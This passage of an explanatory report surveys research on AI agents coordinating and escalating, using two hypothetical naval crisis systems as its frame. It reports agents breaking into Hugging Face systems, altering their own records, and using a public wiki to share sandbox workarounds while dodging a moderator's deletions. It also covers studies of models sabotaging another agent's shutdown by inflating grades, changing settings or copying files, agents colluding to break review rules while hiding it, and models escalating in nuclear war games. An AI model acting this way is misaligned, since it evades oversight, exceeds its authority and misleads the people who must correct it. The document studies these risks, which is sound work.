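The basic counts are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues used simple text searches to identify the agents on the board and their messages, and they estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about motives are less certain because they depend on an AI model's reading of the transcripts.

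That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators used it because the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. They caught it making errors and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. They could not rule out that it had deceived them, though they noticed no specific case. They also found that agents had altered small parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always in what looked like minor tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to alter records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This conflicts with the investigators' finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts they received.

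OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so much of the rest is paraphrased. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI's own report agrees with the main outline of events.

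### The abandoned wiki

The second case began in May but became public only in September. OpenAI agents working on timed web-research tasks were allowed to read websites but not to write on them. They found a way to post on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the activity from the wiki. Citing their work, *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks. The agents chose their own names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents.

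A human moderator noticed and began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. In response, the agents created backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which put them last in the deletion order.

Within days of the first reports, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that researchers considered the agents behind the newly found incidents a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had an ordinary research task, so their case makes it harder to blame the July events on hacking tests alone. But it is not independent confirmation, because the same company built both groups of agents and had seen improvised message boards in its training runs since the same month.

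### Coordination, belief and authority

Tomer Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and previously studied how people communicate in disasters, argues that there are three separate questions about such a group: whether it coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate, and whether it stays within its authority. Doing well on one does not ensure that it does well on the others.

The Hugging Face case supports his view. The agents coordinated well enough to reach results that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But their central belief, that OpenAI's scorer would read the transcripts, was false as far as the investigators could tell. The agents broke into another company's systems partly to learn about this supposed check, when they could apparently have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

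Simon explains the error with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the fact helped cause it. The agents had taken their belief about the scorer from a document and repeated it to each other, so more agreement added no evidence. Signed messages could not help, because a signature shows who made a claim, not whether it is true. System A and System B could likewise agree and be wrong if both relied on the same faulty ship-tracking data.

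The third question differs because agents often knew they were exceeding their authority. Better information would have changed what they did and might have spared Hugging Face, but submitting the flags they had worked out would still have been cheating.

Simon also suggests that a group corrects its mistakes when members can check a claim and have a reason to. Two episodes in the investigation fit this. The agents' environments sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that memory shortages were the cause. That theory lost support when other agents reported restarts without a shortage. The belief about the scorer persisted, and it was much harder to test because an agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer. Simon points out that nobody has measured how often the agents corrected each other.

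### Were they like a crowd in a disaster?

Simon compares the agents more broadly to people who lose their usual means of communication in an earthquake or an attack. Research on disasters shows that these people move to whatever channel still works, form new groups, make up rules and often make sacrifices to help strangers. His closest human parallel comes from his own study of the search for three kidnapped Israeli teenagers, when a military gag order cut off official news and people used WhatsApp to get around it.

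This fits the Hugging Face agents quite well as a description, but it fits the wiki less well because Simon's sources document neither assigned roles nor self-sacrifice there. He treats the agents' talk of altruism cautiously, since what a model writes about its motives may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

The comparison is much weaker as an explanation. If pressure and the lack of an approved channel were enough, other capable agents in the same position should organise too. Simon cites a test called Silo-Bench, in which agents had to combine information split among them. They needed to coordinate and communicated actively, but they often failed to reach a correct joint answer. In groups of 50 or more, they never solved the hardest tasks. OpenAI's account explains why the July agents did better: they had learned to collaborate in training. Simon accepts that training may have triggered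 the behaviour. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to put agents without that training under the same pressure.

People in a disaster crowd also have different backgrounds and interests, whereas most of the July agents were copies of one model. When many of them made the same choice, it was closer to one decision repeated than to hundreds of independent decisions. They had the same principal and were mostly looking for the same information, and an agent could share a discovery without helping a rival.

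## What could lead systems with different owners to coordinate

Unlike the July agents, System A and System B would have different owners, and each government would want its system to side with it. Researchers have studied four possible reasons such systems could still coordinate: repeated dealings, similar models, a bias toward other AI systems, and bargaining that goes further than anyone authorised. Almost all the evidence comes from simulated markets and staged office tasks, and none of it involves states.

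### Repeated dealings without an agreement

Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high without discussing them, which economists call tacit collusion. If one cuts its price, the other follows, and both soon earn less. Once each station expects this, neither has much reason to cut.

It works only if the sellers care enough about later profits. Suppose that in every round each seller either keeps its price high or undercuts the other, and define four quantities:

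- *R*, the reward, is what each earns in a round when both keep prices high.
- *T*, the temptation, is what a seller earns in the round when it undercuts a rival whose price is still high.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each earns in a round when both charge the low, competitive price.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is how much one unit of profit in the next round is worth now, on a scale from 0 to 1.

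*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. Both sellers keep prices high until someone undercuts, and then charge the low price forever. A seller that never undercuts earns *R* every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A seller that undercuts earns *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

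The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (*T* = 3, *R* = 2 and *P* = 1) give a threshold of 1/2. A seller will keep its price high if it values the next round's profit at 60% of today's, but will undercut if it values it at 40%. The discount factor also falls when the relationship may end soon, because there may be no next round in which to punish a seller that undercuts.

Under this condition, high prices can last, but a program won't necessarily find them. Calvano and colleagues gave the classic demonstration that programs can do so in 2020, using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries prices and keeps a running score of how profitable each one is in each situation. Their programs could not send messages and had no instruction to cooperate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program undercut the other, the other cut its own price, and both then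 gradually returned to high prices. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the result held when the sellers had different costs, when demand varied at random and when the number of firms changed.

Later work makes the finding look less general. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, cite studies in which Q-learning collusion depended on the programs' settings and on how alike the programs were. They also ran a tournament of seven other learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Excluding one program that often kept prices high, 20 of the 21 pairings ended at competitive prices. Many of these programs learned slowly, and some pairs needed millions of rounds to settle.

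Language models need far fewer rounds. Keppo and colleagues had agents built on a DeepSeek model sell a product for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs per condition. The agents did not know the formula for demand, and their instructions specified how much to value future profit. The competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. Two patient agents settled at $1.80 on average, after about 195 rounds, and their written reasoning often mentioned avoiding a price war. Changing the sellers usually weakened the effect:

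| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that ignores the future | 10% |
| Two agents, one of which cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The third row matches an extension of the theory. If a seller notices undercutting only with probability *ρ*, the minimum discount factor for its rival rises to (*T* − *R*)/[(*T* − *R*) + *ρ*(*R* − *P*)]. With the payoffs above and a one-in-four chance of detection, that minimum is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

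The second row fits the theory less well. An agent that ignores the future has a discount factor of 0, so the theory predicts no collusion, yet prices stayed 10% above the competitive level. Fear of punishment therefore can't be the whole explanation. Keppo and colleagues note that language models have been trained on textbooks about how firms compete, but do not claim to know why the agents priced as they did.

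Whether AI agents coordinate can depend on details of their set-up. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, agents that set one price per round after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high when matched against each other. Agents that read a summary and chose a mix of prices every 25 or 50 rounds drifted toward competition. An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

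Some evidence also comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

Restraint between two navies would be the equivalent of a high price. Suppose System A detects that whenever it recommends challenging one of B's patrol boats, B challenges one of A's the next day. System B detects the same pattern. After a year, both systems might recommend ignoring small intrusions. The systems would have exchanged no messages, and no official would have chosen the policy, though a minister might well welcome having fewer confrontations.

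### Similar models that choose alike

If two rivals build their systems on the same model and ask it the same question with the same information, they will often get the same answer. Competing companies could easily end up using the same model, since only a few developers make the strongest ones. Models sold under different names may also be related. The agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, for example, ran on a model that DeepSeek made by training an Alibaba model to reason like DeepSeek's own.

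A system that expects its rival to make the same choice might cooperate for that reason alone. In the same prisoner's dilemma, let *q* be the probability that both systems choose alike. A system that cooperates gets 2 if the other matches it and 0 otherwise, so it expects 2*q*. A system that defects gets 1 if the other matches it and 3 otherwise, so it expects 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating looks better when *q* is above 3/4. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because System A's choice does not cause System B's, and A earns more by defecting whatever B does. No one knows which argument a language model would follow in a real crisis.

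Similar models could also coordinate more simply, by picking whichever option stands out. Schelling called such options focal points, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Two navies that need a boundary might both pick the line midway between their coasts without discussing it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) cites several studies in which language models reliably settled on the same convention. It adds that, according to preliminary work, success depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge (each side knows the convention, knows that the other knows it, and so on).

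Tests of whether similar agents coordinate more easily have had mixed results. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a larger model paired with a smaller one kept prices almost as high as two equal models did, but they took about 458 rounds to get there, with the smaller model following the larger one's lead. Language models paired with Q-learning programs never settled on a shared price, which suggests that a difference in the kind of program matters more than a difference in size. Sharing a base model doesn't ensure coordination either, since Hammond and colleagues' two copies of GPT-3.5, which had different driving rules, usually got in each other's way.

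Systems can make the same choice without cooperating. Two copies of a cautious model might both recommend staying on alert, which is the outcome A and B want to avoid. Some problems require different choices. If two ships meet in a narrow channel, one has to go first, and identical systems with identical information may both wait or both move. They may also misread a threat in the same way.

### Favour toward other AI systems

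An AI system might favour another AI system because of what that system is or because of how it writes. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested the second possibility. The researchers asked language models to choose between two items, such as products or research papers, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models mostly chose the item that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had described. The researchers warn that AI systems making economic decisions could discriminate against people in general.

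*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable sign that models gave extra credit to their own text, so the result does not show loyalty. The models seem to share a taste for a certain kind of writing, and some of that writing may have been better. The texts also came from models that are now several generations old. A shared taste could still matter. If System A has to rank a plan by State A's foreign ministry against one drafted by System B, it might rate System B's plan higher because of the prose.

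A more direct test of favouritism is whether a model will protect another model from being shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models staged office tasks where following instructions would harm another AI agent. In one task, the model had to grade the other agent's work, and a failing grade meant the agent would be shut down. In another, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, and the other agent's files were too old to qualify. The models learned how well they had worked with the other agent before, but nobody asked them to protect it.

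All eight models sometimes protected another agent by inflating grades, changing shutdown settings or copying the agent's files to another server. They did this more often for agents that had been cooperative, in up to 99% of runs, but they also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative. The researchers suggested that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

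An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the main result but casts doubt on solidarity as the explanation. It repeated the tests on five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with models protecting better colleagues more. It then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. Across four models, the human and the AI were not protected to significantly different degrees. Models that inflate a grade to save a human colleague are still disobeying instructions, but they are not favoring machines over people.

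The exact rates are less dependable than the pattern. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash, which produced some of the most striking results, differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter and colleagues also got different numbers when they ran that model again. According to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with a partner's shutdown almost every time, compared with about 15% of the time for an agent that was not a partner. Giving Gemini more time to reason raised its rate but lowered the rates for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 when they were given more time.

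Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford removed the office task and told groups of agents only to explore their surroundings. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), agents from 17 models sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The rate rose when more agents were involved and when the shutdown looked permanent, and fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban only partly reduced the sabotage, but giving the agents an unrelated task stopped nearly all of it. Agents with a job to do, as System A would have, may therefore behave much better than agents without one.

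None of these experiments made the agents rivals. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) came closer. In one of its seven settings, an agent had just enough computing time to finish its work before a deadline when a second agent arrived and could not start. The first agent could help only by giving up some of its place in the queue. Agents from all five model families sometimes did, with Grok 4.3 the most willing. A company's agent that did this would be giving away something that belonged to the company.

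Cassel and colleagues also varied which model they said the second agent was. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own family better, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse. Averaged over the settings, a model's treatment of its own family differed from its treatment of others by at most 13 percentage points, though within a single setting a model's treatment of different recipients varied by up to 75 points.

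Other findings suggest that this kind of favour would be weak in a crisis. Claude helped less when it had to give up more to do so. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent they were managing 43% of the time, but supported a distressed agent of equal rank only 14% of the time. A rival's system would not be under their management. Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, do not claim to know the models' motives, or whether concern for other agents played any part in the Hugging Face attack.

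The most worrying case for A and B might involve a fault report. Suppose the two governments agree that each system must report any malfunction in the other, and that a report suspends the link. System A detects that System B has been misreading its radar. If A has learned to protect agents it works well with, it might understate the problem, and both governments would keep relying on bad data.

### Bargains that go beyond the mandate

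Governments might authorise contact between their systems but say little about what the systems may offer. Human negotiators have a mandate that sets out what they can discuss and how much they can concede. An AI system could have one too, but no mandate covers every offer that might come up in an unfamiliar crisis.

Suppose State A allows System A to negotiate ship movements around the damaged cable. System B proposes that both navies withdraw twenty miles instead of ten if State A also pauses its surveillance flights. Nobody in A's government has said whether System A may discuss the flights. If its developers trained it to reach agreements, it may treat silence as permission and reply that a two-day pause is possible. The defence minister can reject the joint proposal, but B will still know that A might trade the flights.

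Researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech have published the nearest thing to a test of coordination between systems with different owners, although their agents were colleagues, not rivals. The Polish news report *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę* (Rzeczpospolita) describes the design. Pairs of agents each did a series of ten tasks, such as testing computer code, then judged each other's work. They earned a shared bonus for every correct verdict. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. The average log was 5,289 characters long, but an agent could send at most 1,000 characters per turn. If the agents followed the rules, they had to reject work that was usually right and lose the bonus.

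In 94% of the series, the two agents broke the rule together at least once, and in 79% this became their normal practice. How they came to do so depended on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually negotiated openly in the chat and agreed to accept each other's work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically broke the rule first and the other copied it after seeing the bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same decision separately and said nothing about it. A supervisor who searched the chat for an explicit deal would have caught many of the Gemini pairs but missed most of the Claude pairs.

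The 94% figure is a poor guide to how often agents would betray a principal. The rule was impossible to satisfy, and breaking it usually produced the right verdict, so many human employees might have ignored it too. The shared bonus also gave the agents a common interest, whereas A and B disagree about who owns the coast. The way the agents treated their instructions does carry over to the crisis. One wrote that it should reject the work under the rules, but that the rules were only a guideline and the reward depended on accuracy. A system could reason about its mandate the same way if it believed a slightly broader deal would end the crisis.

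Agents with competing goals do not always reach a deal. In Cassel and colleagues' queue experiment, one Gemini agent that could not run its work sent the other a fake system message saying that the simulation was over and telling it to cancel its jobs. Agents that received messages like this generally recognized the deception. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among groups of Claude agents, but also sabotage and failures to coordinate. It says that agents still have trouble treating one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, which would be the situation of System A and System B. Reid and colleagues' framework includes the risk that systems allowed to talk openly might also communicate in ways their overseers cannot detect.

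### What remains when the models are secret

If two states trained their own models, kept them secret and expected to be deceived, much of what makes coordination work in these experiments would be missing.

Coordination based on similarity would be weakened most, because the two systems probably wouldn't be copies of each other, and neither government could prove to its own system that they were. The two models would still have learned from much of the same public text, so both might pick the obvious midpoint on a map. But even that could fail if each state trained its system to suspect obvious offers from the other. Loyalty between the systems also looks unlikely, since the agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study did less for strangers, and a rival's secret system would be almost a complete stranger. The preference for model-written text is harder to rule out, because it doesn't require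 System A to know anything about System B.

Two sides can practice tacit restraint without knowing how each other's models work, as long as each can see what the other does and expects to meet it again. Two navies that patrol the same coast every day meet both conditions in peacetime, and restraint is easier with only two parties. But secrecy makes it harder to sustain. When a state hides its submarines, its rival is less likely to detect a violation, which raises the threshold for cooperation. Keppo and colleagues' model also assumes no false alarms. Some would occur at sea, and a system that punished every apparent violation could end a year of restraint after a false alarm caused by a fishing boat. A three-day crisis may be too short for two systems to learn restraint, so they would have to learn it beforehand.

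To bargain beyond their mandates, two systems need only an authorised channel and a deal that both rate highly. Secrecy would not prevent this, and it could begin with the first exchange of messages. A state that expects deception would train its system to doubt what the other side tells it. That training might keep System A from believing a false radar track, but System A could still offer something its government never meant to trade.

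## When the systems escalate instead

One danger of a link between rivals is that a system offers the other side too much. System A and System B could also bring the two navies closer to a fight while staying loyal to their governments and following their instructions. Nobody has observed real crisis systems doing this. The evidence comes from war games between language models, tests of single models, and a stock market crash in 2010.

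### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The first studies appeared in 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed.

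Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, came closer to the A and B case. He made three models the leaders of opposing nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it trusted its opponent.
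2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it would do and, separately, a private action, which could be different.
4. Both actions took effect together, so neither model could wait to see what the other did.

The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The program generated them at random, though Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, attributes them to the models' own choices.

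In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the battle area. Three games reached all-out strategic nuclear war, two of them only because an accident escalated a less severe action. Payne's paper also gives 95% for games in which the two sides signalled nuclear action. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% for threats, but Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%.

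Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, starting with a symbolic gesture, and no model ever chose any of them. Models that de-escalated did so by fighting less hard. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

Payne also concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. The other 73% include cases where the opponent carried on as before, so the figure shows that threats usually failed, but not how often they led to escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often did not back them up, so the result may reflect one model's empty threats more than threats in general. Tactical nuclear strikes worked no better, with opponents backing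 down after 14% or 18% of them, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses.

Deadlines reversed the ranking of the models. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signaled restraint and acted with it, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it behaved this way for 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack.

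Good behaviour early in a crisis was a poor guide to later behaviour in other games too. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but in the middle range, from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Likewise, a year of accurate ship tracks from System B would be weak evidence about what it will send in a crisis.

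Models could disclose their accidents in public statements, but Payne quotes several that planned to exploit the confusion instead. One reasoned that its accident might give cover for a deliberate nuclear move it was about to make. State A would badly want State B to disclose such an accident, but B's system might see an advantage in keeping quiet.

Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not reliably produce restraint either. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each result comes from a single game.

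### What the rules rewarded

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The scoring in his game partly explains it. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and gained nothing.

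The game also didn't let the two sides settle on a compromise of the kind Fearon describes, so it can't show whether the models would have found one. Each game ended when one side built up a winning lead or surrendered, when both launched all-out nuclear attacks, or when time ran out, in which case the side with more territory won.

Communication was also limited, because each model received its opponent's signal only on the next turn, along with the opponent's action. A threat therefore arrived too late to deter the move it was aimed at, and two models could not agree to stand down at the same moment. By contrast, System A and System B could exchange a hundred messages before either navy moved.

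The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One told both leaders that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Another awarded an entire mineral deposit to whoever held more territory on turn 15. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of time pressure from those of the story, because the deadlines came with texts like these.

In his defence, the same rules produced very different behaviour. The two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns avoiding escalation, so the rules did not force it. The models' own tendencies must matter too, though 21 games are too few to measure how much. According to Live Science, the study had not been peer reviewed. All three companies have since released newer models.

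A smaller experiment suggests that a system's instructions may matter more than the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. They let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

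League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results can't settle the question. Their setup also differed from Payne's in two ways, the open goals and the free choice of moves, and they don't know which one mattered. Other analysts blame the escalation on training data that has a lot of Cold War strategy and much less about how crises end peacefully.

Still, their third version is uncomfortably close to how a government would use such a system. State A would order System A to protect the cable and keep B's navy away, rather than let it pick its own goals, and State B would give System B a matching order. If objectives drive escalation, a cautious model is only a partial safeguard, and the wording of the order is itself a security decision.

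### Advice that changes when someone asks again

A duty officer who consults System A will usually see one answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured how much such answers depend on chance and on the wording of the question. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country in charge and some of the text. They ran every version five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

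Nuclear use made up under 2% of responses for every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use ranged from 8% of responses for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this happened on 42% of prompts.

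Suppose System A recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation. If ten officers ask separately, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Asking several times and comparing the answers would help, but a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

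The name of the country affected the models' responses more than extra sentences about a threat to its survival did. Nuclear options made up an average of 31% of responses across the models when North Korea was making the decision and 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states do have different nuclear doctrines. But if State A asks its system to respond as if it were State B, the answer may depend heavily on what the model learned about B's reputation, and A could prepare for a threat that B has no plan to make.

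The benchmark also supports the complaint about menus. In a small follow-up, the models could reject all the listed actions and propose something else. They did so in 19% of the escalation responses and in 14 of 24 responses about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original list had not offered.

Language can also change the advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final round of a fictional contest over a resource. Each model advised Alpha, which had nuclear weapons ready to launch, against Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor morality. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha far behind, level or far ahead.

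When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When Alpha was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of English runs and 0% of Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with Alpha winning easily, launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

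Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning was responsible. When given an English prompt and told to reason in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when far ahead. When given the same prompt but told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. The seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, which was 40% with the English prompt alone.

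The Japanese answers mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths more often. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is full of such associations, which is plausible but hard to check without the training data. Claude also translated the prompts, and its wording could have influenced the results. But the effect also appeared in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the translation.

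Choosing a particular language would be a poor safety measure, given how Gemini's behavior changed in French. If a government tested System A in English and then used it in another language, it would not know how the system would behave.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
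| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, a single question | Under 2% of responses |
| Touchent, a final round with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, since a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one when answering a question. The table also doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would advise a minister about a cut cable. None of the tests included a human baseline, so they don't show whether experts would have been steadier.

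### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Payne's game was turn-based, so each model had as long as it needed to decide. Real automated systems react to each other continuously. The best-known example of what can go wrong is from finance, and the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of it in September 2010.

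Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. The regulators traced the crash through the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies:

- At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price.
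- High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. By 2:41 they were selling them again to limit their risk, largely to one another. All this trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.
- In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.
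- At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price soon began to recover.

Individual shares took longer to settle. A few sold for a cent and others for $100,000, but by about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest, and closed 348 points down.

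The regulators' account is incomplete. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed, but the feedback between trading programs is less disputed. One program sold more when trading was heavy, even though much of that trading was other programs passing the same contracts around.

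The same kind of loop could form between two alert systems. Suppose each system answers the other's last move with one *k* times as strong. If *k* is 0.8, each response is weaker than the one before, and the exchange dies out. If *k* is 1.1, each response is 10% stronger, and the 48th is about 97 times as strong as the first move. The escalation is the same at any speed. With one response every 12 hours, it takes 24 days to reach that point, and ministers have time to notice and intervene. With one every two seconds, it takes 96 seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to stop it.

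### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, applied this idea to armed conflict in *Army of None* (2018). In a "flash war", automated systems on two sides would react to each other and start or widen a conflict before any person decided to. In Payne's summary of Scharre's work, the danger comes when "algorithmic speed outpaces human deliberation".

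Competition could push rivals to automate their defences. If A's defences react in seconds and B's wait for an officer, B could lose ships before anyone approves a response. Each side also keeps its system's rules secret because a rival could exploit them, so nobody can test the two systems together before a crisis. Each system may work as designed and still trigger a response from the other that neither government expected.

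In the A and B case, one of B's patrol boats might turn sharply to avoid a fishing boat. System A treats the turn as an approach and switches on the radar that guides its missiles. System B detects the radar and jams it. System A has now lost sight of the patrol boat, just after what looked like a hostile turn, and its rules call for a warning shot. Each system had a defensible reason for each response, and the whole sequence has taken less than a minute.

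Jacobs reports that James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen, warned after Payne's study that AI agents could amplify each other's responses. Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that existing AI could speed up escalation spirals while flooding leaders with information. Both arguments are about the future, and no war is known to have started this way.

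Some differences between markets and war make a flash war less likely than the market comparison suggests. Trading programs in 2010 could buy and sell without human approval. Most military AI in known use recommends actions to people, and requiring a person to sign off breaks the loop, at least if that person really checks the recommendation. Ships and troops also move slowly. A system can recommend a withdrawal or an attack in a second, but a frigate needs about half an hour to cover ten miles. Finally, every officer knows that firing a shot is not routine in the way a share trade is.

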